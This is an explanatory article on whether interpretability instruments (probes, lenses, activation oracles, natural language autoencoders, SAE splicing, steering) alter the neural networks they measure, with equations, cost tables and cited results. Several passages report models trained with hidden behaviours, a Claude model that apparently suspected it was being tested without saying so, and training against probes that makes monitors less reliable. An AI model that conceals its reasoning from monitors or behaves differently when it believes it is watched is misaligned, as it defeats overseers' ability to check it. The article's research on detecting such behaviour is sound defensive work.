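# When measuring a neural network changes it: read-only and perturbing instruments in interpretability

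## What it means for a measurement to change a neural network

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. With language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, researchers copy the network's internal numbers and decode them, overwrite some of the numbers and watch the output, or ask the model how it reached an answer. Some of these methods leave the computation unchanged, but others alter it, so the researcher must infer how the original network works from measurements of an altered one. The host model is the network under measurement, as it would run with nothing attached. An instrument is anything a researcher adds to a run to learn about it.

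### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position.

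Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the layers in a way that much of the field has taken up. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back:

$$x_{\ell,t} = x_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is what the layer's attention part adds, and $m$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The stream after any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token. Layers pass information to each other through this sum, so anything an instrument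 adds to it at layer 10 stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention is the only operation that makes tokens depend on one another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. An attention head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output at position $t$ is a weighted average of values,

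$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The better a query matches a key, the more of that token's value comes across. Both sums stop at $t$, because a mask gives later tokens zero weight. The output at a position thus depends only on that token and the ones before it, which, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, note, is what makes it possible to generate text one token at a time.

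The mask also limits where a disturbance can spread. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer for reading and editing activations, which are arranged in a grid with tokens as columns and layers as rows. Editing one cell can change other cells only in higher rows, and only in the same column or in columns to its right.

To write text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one, and the program appends that token to the input. Recomputing the activations of every earlier token at each step would mostly repeat work already done, so programs keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. A first pass over the prompt fills the cache, and each later step processes only the newest token, adds its key and value, and looks up the rest. The model does not reprocess old tokens. If an instrument alters an activation during the first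 pass, the keys and values computed from that activation therefore stay in the cache after the researcher removes the instrument, and the model uses them when it processes every later token.

### Hooks

The usual way to attach an instrument is a hook, a piece of code that runs each time a chosen layer has finished. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, describes how hooks work in its documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. The hook receives the layer's output and can return a new value to replace it. If the hook returns nothing, the layer's output goes on to the next layer. Garçon, a tool that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built at Anthropic to inspect models too large for one computer, follows the same rule. Their two simplest examples, a function that saves a copy of an activation and a function that sets one neuron to zero,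 differ by a couple of lines of code.

Read-only and perturbing hooks differ so little that it is easy to use the wrong one. A hook can return nothing and still change the run if its code modifies the layer's output in place instead of working on a copy. Fixed weights don't guarantee that a hook was read-only either. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used temporary hooks to zero, scale, replace and add noise to activations, all without changing the models' weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) switches a model's prediction from "Paris" to "Rome" with a few lines of hook code.

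### Two runs, compared

We can tell whether an instrument perturbs a host model by comparing two runs on the same input. In the first run, nothing is attached, and we record the model's activations $h_{\ell,t}$ and output probabilities. In the second, we attach the instrument and record the activations $h'_{\ell,t}$ and output probabilities again, leaving out anything that belongs to the instrument itself, such as a probe's score. The instrument is non-perturbing if the two records match. "Match" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about an instrument often have different meanings in mind.

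A measurement can leave a network unchanged in the sense that the runs with and without it compute the same function in exact arithmetic. That means $h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t}$ for every input, layer $\ell$ and position $t$, where $h$ is the residual stream without the measurement and $h'$ is the residual stream with it. We can check this on paper from the equation for the residual stream. A hook that copies a vector adds no term to that equation, so the equality holds, but a hook that adds a vector does add a term, and the equality fails.

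A stricter reading requires the two records for any particular run to agree bit for bit on real hardware. Computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, so two programs for the same formula can give slightly different numbers. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a choice between two families of interpretability software. One rewrites each model from scratch so that hooks fit neatly, which introduces numerical mismatches with the original. The other wraps the original code and keeps its exact behaviour. Matching bits do not prove that the function is the same, because a hook might add a number so small that rounding removes it on every input anyone has tried.

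Leaving a network unchanged can also mean that its outputs keep the same distribution. A sampler picks each token partly at random, so two runs without the instrument can produce different texts. A difference between one text produced with the instrument and one without therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the instrument changed the network. The probability of each possible text given the prompt should be the same with and without the instrument. An instrument that draws a number from the sampler's random number generator will change which text comes out but not these probabilities.

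Output checks can also miss a change inside the model. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma a question about the capital of Russia and replaced the activation at the Russia token with the one from the same prompt about Japan. When they made the replacement at any layer up to 21, the answer became Tokyo. From layer 22 on, it stayed Moscow, because later tokens already held the information needed for the answer. Someone checking only the answers would have judged the later edits harmless, although each had replaced an entire activation.

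The right standard depends on the claim. Explaining why the model produced one particular output requires activations that match the original trace, meaning the activations of the run that produced it. For a claim about how often a model refuses some request, the same distribution of outputs is enough.

### The same problem in software

Programmers knew of this problem, which they call the probe effect, long before anyone put hooks on language models. *Out-Of-Place debugging* (2018) explains that a debugger slows a program down and adds communication between its parts, which changes the program's behaviour and makes the bug harder to reproduce. Programmers call a bug that disappears under the debugger a "heisenbug".

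Titzer, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Non-intrusive Dynamic Instrumentation for WebAssembly*, call a monitor intrusive if it has side effects on the program's state. They treat slower execution and extra memory use as a separate matter. Whether a monitor is intrusive depends on both the monitor and the technique used to implement it. In their example, a program reads its own code as data, so a monitor that injects code into the program could disturb it, while the same monitor inside an emulator would not. Similarly, whether a probe disturbs a language model depends on how it copies the model's activations.

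Researchers in runtime verification, who build monitors that check programs as they run, call the property they want transparency. They usually express it as a bisimulation, according to *Correctly Communicating Software* (2024), which means roughly that the monitored and the unmonitored component can match each other step for step. Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas (2025), in *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection*, give a somewhat looser definition for networks of services that exchange messages. Their monitors look for deadlocks, circles of services in which each waits for another. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the operation that adds monitors to a network $N_0$, and $\mathcal{M}^{-1}$ the operation that strips them off. The monitoring is transparent if two conditions hold:

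- Whenever $N_0$ can reach a state $N_1$, the monitored network $\mathcal{M}(N_0)$ can reach a state that becomes $N_1$ once the monitors are gone.
- Whatever state $\mathcal{M}(N_0)$ reaches, it can continue to one that, with the monitors stripped off, $N_0$ could also have reached.

The first condition means that monitoring removes no behaviour, and the second means that it adds none. When a language model makes one pass over a fixed text, it can follow only one path, so the definition requires only that the activations be the same with and without monitoring. The definition is too weak for sampled text because it covers which states are possible but not how often they occur. An instrument that made a rare answer ten times as common would still satisfy the definition.

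Rowicki and colleagues judge the monitors' verdicts by a separate criterion, preciseness, which requires the monitors to report every deadlock and only real ones. They warn against relying on preciseness alone. A monitor that blocked all activity in a network with no deadlock yet would be perfectly precise, because no deadlock could then arise.

### A true report and an unchanged model

In interpretability, too, whether an instrument changed the model and whether its report is true are separate questions. A small experiment by Zahedi and colleagues illustrates this. They gave Gemma the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". To reach that answer by reasoning, the model has to identify the state as Texas, a word the prompt does not contain.

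The first instrument was a lens, which decodes a copied activation into its highest-scoring words. It found "Texas" at the Dallas token, among the top five words from layer 6, and at the last token of the prompt, as the top word at layer 25, just before "Austin" appeared. Copying the activations did not change the run. The second reading suggests that the model holds "Texas" at the last token and works out "Austin" from it there.

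The researchers then replaced the part of the activation that the lens decodes as "Texas" with a stronger "California" component at a chosen cell, and let the layers above recompute. Making this swap at the Dallas token in layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento". Over 40 pairs of American cities, the same kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, and random edits never did. At the last token, it worked for at most 8% of pairs. Editing that token on the Dallas question made the model answer "California", the name of the state, so the edit had certainly taken effect, but the model did not use it to work out a capital.

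The read-only instrument left the model unchanged, but its output could easily lead to a false conclusion. The reading was accurate in the narrow sense, since "Texas" really is decodable at the last token, but it doesn't follow that the model uses "Texas" there. The intervention changed the model and found a real cause. Interventions can mislead as well. The Dallas-token swap succeeded for only 38% of pairs when made along a different lens's directions, and anyone who had tried only that version would have underestimated how much the state matters. These results come from one model and one form of question, and only from items the model got right (25 of the 46 American ones). They show that "is it decodable here?" and "is it used here?" can have different answers, but not how often they do.

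### Routes from the instrument to the host

An instrument can act on the host model in four ways.

The most direct way for a measurement to change a neural network is to write to its activations, as the "California" edit did. The effect reaches later layers through the residual stream, and later tokens when they attend to the altered keys and values.

Adding text to the context can change later activations even though no one edits them directly, because each added token gets its own keys and values, which all later tokens can attend to. The causal mask prevents a question placed after the model's answer from altering the activations that produced the answer, but a request to reason first comes before the answer and can change it.

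An instrument can also change the numerical execution, meaning the order and precision of the arithmetic, without changing the formulas. For example, Dumas notes that reading out attention weights requires switching the model to a slower implementation of attention, so the researcher replaces part of the running program to look at it.

A probe that leaves a run untouched can still have an effect later through feedback, since someone may use its score to halt the output or train the next version of the model. Titzer and colleagues similarly distinguish between a software probe that runs in step with a program, and can therefore react to it and influence it, and a log that someone reads afterwards, which cannot.

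| Instrument | What it does | Route to the host model |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, lenses and activation explainers | Copy an activation and decode it elsewhere into a label, a word or a sentence | None by design; copying may change the numerical execution |
| Spliced-in sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Rewrites an activation as a few active features and passes on an approximate rebuild | Writes to activations |
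| SAE with error term | Adds back what the rebuild missed | Writes to activations, with a value equal to the original except for rounding |
| Steering vector | Adds a direction that pushes behaviour one way | Writes to activations |
| Patching and ablation | Overwrite an activation with one from another run, or with zero or an average | Write to activations |
| Elicited reasoning and self-reports | Ask the model to write out its reasoning or describe its own state | Add text to the context |
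| One-way attention mask | Lets extra positions read the host's keys and values, and hides those positions from the host | None by design; may change the numerical execution |
| Late-activated LoRA adapter | Switches on a small trained addition to the weights once the host has processed its tokens | None on tokens already processed; changes the activations of those that follow |

The table has no row for feedback because feedback depends on what people do with a reading, and it can arise with any instrument listed.

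## Reading a copy of the activations: probes, lenses and activation explainers

The least intrusive instruments all use a hook to copy an activation while the host model runs. They then analyze only the copy, sometimes long after the run has finished. The analysis ranges from one weighted sum to a complete run of another language model.

### Probes, lenses and encoders

A linear probe turns an activation $h$ of length $d$ into a single score:

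$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $b$ is a single number. To build a probe for positive film reviews, for example, a researcher runs the host model on many labelled reviews, saves the activation at a chosen layer for each one, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that positive reviews score higher than negative ones. The host model's weights stay fixed.

A probe needs labelled examples and detects only what the labels mark. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It takes the matrix $W_U$ that the model applies after its last layer to score every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

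$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

(In practice the model's final normalisation step comes first.) The result is roughly the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Early layers tend to give poor readings because $W_U$ fits the last layer's activations, not theirs. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained map for each layer, decoding $A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. Tong and Yu (2026) note in *Bypass Observation* that this makes early layers easier to read.

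The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also be used to read activations. It computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$, a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the researcher looks up what the active features stand for. The SAE's decoder rebuilds the activation from these features, but a researcher who only wants to read can leave it out, so that nothing is passed back to the host network.

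These methods take little compute and don't change the model's computation, but they aren't always informative. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding it. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Logit lens and SAE readings, taken from activations on 50 generic prompts, added little on any type of model. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied texts and used none of its internals. The most useful activation-reading tool described the activations in sentences.

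### Explainers that need a second run

Describing an activation in sentences requires a language model. Patchscopes, a method from Google researchers, uses the host network itself, in a separate run. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They ran a 40-layer model on the phrase and copied the activation at "Wales" from each layer. They then ran the model on a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions (such as Syria, a country in the Middle East) and ends in a placeholder, "x". They replaced the activation at the placeholder with one of the copies and let the model continue writing. If the copied activation already represents the princess, the model should describe her.

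In symbols, the host $M$ reads a text $S$ and yields an activation $h_{\ell,i}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. A model $M^*$ then reads an inspection prompt $T$, and during that run the researcher makes the replacement

$$\bar{h}_{\ell^*,i^*} \leftarrow f(h_{\ell,i})$$

where $f$ usually leaves the vector as it is. The inserted activation alters everything computed from it in the run on $T$, and the method depends on that. The run on $S$ stays as it was. Even when $M$ and $M^*$ are the same network, the two runs keep separate activations and separate KV caches.

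Applying the same operation within one prompt can perturb the host. Hussein and colleagues did this with two-step questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each step, such as "What is the largest city in the country where sushi originated?" They copied the activation at the end of the question into an earlier position of the same question, and the model often went on to answer correctly. This patch is an intervention because it alters the run under study.

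Activation oracles are language models that researchers train for this kind of reading. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, collect activations $v_i$ from the host and then give the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After an early layer of the oracle's run, they add each copied vector to the activation $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

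$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This is the same steering operation that perturbs a host model, but here it is applied to the oracle. In one test, the hosts were models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It often guessed wrong, and it tended to answer even when its confidence was low, because it was not trained to express doubt.

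An oracle needs someone to think of the question. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes an activation without one. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, an NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the host. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the copied activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original vector. Training adjusts both to reduce

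$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation among activations, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. Each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, so even a single transcript becomes impractical to cover in full beyond roughly ten thousand tokens.

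Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to find out whether the model suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation indicated such a suspicion. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

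Another method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, but the model can then look back over the whole transcript and draw a conclusion it had not drawn while responding. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this gives it less material for new inferences.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Verbalizers and oracles are language models, and can write things that the activation does not contain. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The explanations got broad themes right more often than details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem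 in NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. Applying the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

The training objective is part of the difficulty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text has enough information to identify the activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does, just as an otherwise accurate description can help you find a man in a crowd even if it gets his job wrong.

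An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports them. True accounts of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. They scored higher than fluent accounts of the same activation containing one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The test covered at most 40 conversations, and a stand-in for the monitoring model did the scoring, but the gap is very large. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, report that deleting true claims from an explanation hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the objective gives some preference to truth. They call the trend noisy and the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

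An activation also carries information about the words around it, so an oracle could recover those words and answer from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this *text inversion* makes oracles hard to evaluate, because it can score as well as actually reading the model's state. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with models that had learned facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the text didn't reveal facts such as their favourite food. Oracles answered about 14% of such questions correctly on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. For the open models, the same network without oracle training got about 5% right. Some of what oracles report therefore comes from the host's learned knowledge, although they got most of the questions in this test wrong.

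### Bypass Observation and its cost

Tong and Yu's proposal of September 2026 would make such readers a permanent part of a language model. In their design, called Bypass Observation, a layer computes its output as usual while a reader $O_\ell$ works beside it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad y_\ell = \mathrm{Decode}(O_\ell(h_\ell))$$

The reader can be a lens or a separately trained model that writes summaries. The central rule, the *non-interference axiom*, is that neither the function $F_\ell$ nor its inputs may contain any reading $y$.

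In exact arithmetic, the axiom guarantees that the host computes the same thing with and without readers. The first layer receives the same token vectors either way. Each layer applies the same function and takes no reading as input, so if its input is the same, its output is too. By induction, every layer's activations are the same, and so are the keys and values in the KV cache, which are computed from them. With the same random draws, the sampler then picks the same next token, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

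Tong and Yu add two conditions, deterministic execution and identical numerical kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic). They also treat the axiom as part of the definition of Bypass Observation, so a system that feeds readings back into the model no longer qualifies. The guarantee is therefore sound, but it does not show that a particular piece of software satisfies the axiom.

A reader that leaves the host's results alone can still take a lot of computing. Tong and Yu count multiply-and-add operations for one token in one layer. The four matrices of standard attention take about $4d^2$ operations and the feed-forward part about $8d^2$, which makes $12d^2$. A lens that scores all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary multiplies the activation by a matrix of $d \times V$ numbers. The extra cost, as a share of the layer's own, is

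$$\rho \approx \frac{dV}{12d^2} = \frac{V}{12d}$$

For GPT-3, with $d = 12{,}288$ and $V = 50{,}257$, this comes to 34%. Llama-3 8B has narrower layers ($d = 4{,}096$) and a larger vocabulary ($V = 128{,}256$), and the formula gives 261%. Each of its layers actually takes about $13d^2$ multiply-adds per token, which lowers the figure to 241%, so reading every layer this way would take more than twice as much computation as running the layers themselves.

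A linear probe needs $d$ operations, so its share is $1/(13d)$ for Llama-3 8B, or about 0.002%. Tong and Yu suggest reducing the computation to a level between these extremes by reading fewer layers, using a smaller vocabulary, or replacing the large matrix with a product of two thin ones. The table shows the results of their formulas for both models.

| Reader | Extra computation, GPT-3 | Extra computation, Llama-3 8B |
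|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, every layer | 34% | 241% |
| Full vocabulary, every fourth layer | 8.5% | 60% |
| Vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, every layer | 5.4% | 15% |
| Full vocabulary through two thin matrices (rank 64), every layer | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.0007% | 0.002% |

Memory can be a bigger problem than computation. Saving every score from all 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take about 4.1 million numbers for each token of text.

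Tong and Yu's paper is conceptual. They ran no experiments and calculated the costs from published model sizes. They hope the readings could give early warning of harmful output, but the paper does not test this.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

An accurate reading doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In the Dallas experiment, for example, a lens found "Texas" at a position where changing it rarely affected which capital the model named. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, give another example, from image recognition, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The classifier could succeed on these pictures using the background alone, and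 it largely relied on it. When they tested all four combinations of bird and background, its lowest accuracy on any combination was 51.6%.

They then trained classifiers with a penalty on how strongly the output depended on the background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. With three of the forms, a probe fitted before training could still detect the background almost perfectly, so someone with only the probe's readings would not have known that the classifiers had largely stopped using the background.

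To find out whether a model uses information found in its activations, a researcher has to change that information and see what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this after an NLA explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

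Readings also appear to be weak evidence about what a model would do under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a comparison in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### How much a probe adds to the output

A probe may also add no information beyond what the model's output already shows. Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (April 2026) examined this for probes that detect prediction errors. A language model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top choice, already predicts many of its errors. Carmichael therefore used a regression to remove the part of each token's prediction loss explained by confidence and the length of the activation vector. He trained a linear probe to predict whether the remainder was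 positive, then measured the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, holding the same two factors constant.

This correction lowered the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, it removed 60.3% of the raw probe's apparent signal on average, so most of that signal was already present in the model's output.

The remaining signal differed greatly between models. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.263, while Llama 3.2 3B, of similar size, scored 0.091, close to the level Carmichael considers undetectable. He found the same split in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text with mostly the same method. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, and six with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.297 to 0.106 over the course of training, even though its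 predictions kept improving. Probes with a small hidden layer did not recover the missing signal.

The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. In Pythia, 24 layers and 16 heads always occur together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093, so training evidently matters as well as shape. The results also concern only one kind of information, and a probe for something else might rank the models differently. They are still a reason to test probes on the particular model they will monitor, since neither a model's size nor its skill indicates how much the probes will find.

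### When a reader stops being read-only

A reader can affect later text, later users or later models as soon as someone acts on its score.

Blocking and rerouting are the most immediate cases. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes systems from Google DeepMind and Anthropic in which a cheap probe screens traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model to check. Google DeepMind's probes did at least as well as its Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes and sending 8% of traffic on to Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything.

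Suppose that such a system discards a flagged answer and samples again until one passes. If the model writes answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and the filter lets it through with probability $a(y)$, users receive it with probability

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,a(y')}$$

This equals $p(y)$ for every answer only if the filter treats all answers alike, which would make it useless. The host model itself is unchanged, but the system that people use has a different distribution of outputs, so a study of that system's behaviour has to count the probe as part of it. In a conversation, the filter also affects the host, because a refusal or another model's answer that replaces the host's own becomes part of the context for its next turn.

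Selection works more slowly. A developer can train several versions of a model and release the one with the lowest deception score without altering any of them. But that version may be the one that deceives least or the one on which the probe is least accurate, so a low score is weaker evidence after selection. Readings can also change later models when developers act on them. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used NLA explanations to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, which led it to faulty training data. Repairing such data changes the next model.

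The strongest feedback comes from using a reading in training. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that receive high numerical rewards. Tong and Yu point out that a reader can supply the reward even if its own weights never change and its readings never enter the model's context. Training then favours activations that score well, whether or not the behaviour the score is meant to measure has improved.

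Fel and colleagues measured how training against probes affects them, in language models of up to 32 billion parameters and in image classifiers. Using a probe to penalise an unwanted behaviour reduced that behaviour. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training treated its score as a plain number, but became much worse when training could also adjust the host model's activations directly to lower the score. In most settings, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could read the concept again, so the information had usually changed form rather than disappeared. They therefore recommend checking a monitor in stages after training: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe, other layers, and finally a separate model that sees only the inputs or outputs.

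## Replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction

Reading the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a copied activation does not affect the host model. But many experiments also use the decoder to reconstruct the activation, then pass the reconstruction to the host's later layers in place of the original. The reconstruction is only approximate, so the later layers compute something different, and the model usually predicts text less well. The size of this drop depends on the model, the layer and the SAE, and one common way of reporting it makes it look far smaller than it is.

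### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

With $h$ for the activation, $f$ for the feature strengths and $\hat{h}$ for the reconstruction, the encoder and decoder compute

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the features' strengths, plus a constant vector $b_d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero.

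SAEs differ mainly in how they do this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and trained the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most features inactive, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Penalising the sum also makes the remaining strengths too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the squared error. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves strengths above it unchanged.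 Training then penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU for SAEs on three Qwen3 models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations with some error. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and a typical SAE for it rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of at most 64 feature directions. Most points in a 768-dimensional space can't be written as such a sum, so the reconstruction would be exact only if the model's activations were made of that few features and the SAE had found them.

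### From reading to splicing

Researchers call it splicing when they put the reconstruction back into the host. The hook at layer $\ell$ returns $\hat{h}_\ell$, and every later layer works from what it receives. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this out roughly as

$$h'_\ell = \hat{h}_\ell, \qquad h'_i = F_i(h'_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i > \ell$$

where $F_i$ is the whole of layer $i$, attention included. Researchers usually splice at every token position. All the keys and values above layer $\ell$ then come from rebuilt activations, and the prediction at each token inherits the errors made at earlier tokens as well as its own. On a fixed text, the layers below the splice compute what they always did. When the model is writing, one different token is enough to change those layers too.

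The usual reason to splice is to test the SAE. If the later layers predict just as well from the reconstruction, the features presumably contain the information those layers use. Researchers also splice to edit features. They set one feature to zero in the reconstruction and take the resulting drop in the model's performance as that feature's importance. Both runs in this comparison use an altered model, one with the full reconstruction and one with that feature zeroed, so neither measures the original model.

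### Splice cost

A language model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The splice cost is the rise in this loss when reconstructions replace activations:

$$\Delta = L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{host}}$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Perplexity, $e^{L}$, is easier to picture because it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by $\Delta$, it multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$.

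In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) reported how much the loss of nine models increased when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with at most 64 active features on each model's middle layer and measured the loss on about 18,000 predictions. The last column of the table shows the increase when they handled one dominant direction of the activations separately.

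| Model | Loss of the host (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Splice cost, dominant direction handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19.2% | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17.3% | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.086 |
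| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 0.078 |

Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raises its perplexity from 52.3 to 56.7. Measured in nats, Pythia-6.9B's loss rises about three times as much as GPT-2's and more than twice as much as that of the smaller Pythia-1.4B, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much its loss will rise. These are modest SAEs, trained on five million activations each, and every figure comes from a single training run. Larger SAEs with more training may well do better.

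Early sparse autoencoders did much worse. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is an increase in loss of 0.47 nats, compared with 0.176 nats for a model of the same size in Delisle and Tan's table, although the layers and test texts differ.

The damage also depends on where the reconstruction is spliced in. He and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, on the residual stream and on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Reconstructions of attention outputs damaged the model's predictions most. For the residual stream, the damage was small in the first two layers, jumped in the next few, and then shrank gradually towards the end of the network. Yet the SAEs did reasonably well almost everywhere on the usual measure of reconstruction quality, the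 share of the activations' variance explained. Allowing 160 active features instead of 80 barely changed that share but generally improved the predictions. Someone choosing an SAE by variance explained alone could easily pick one that perturbs the model more than necessary.

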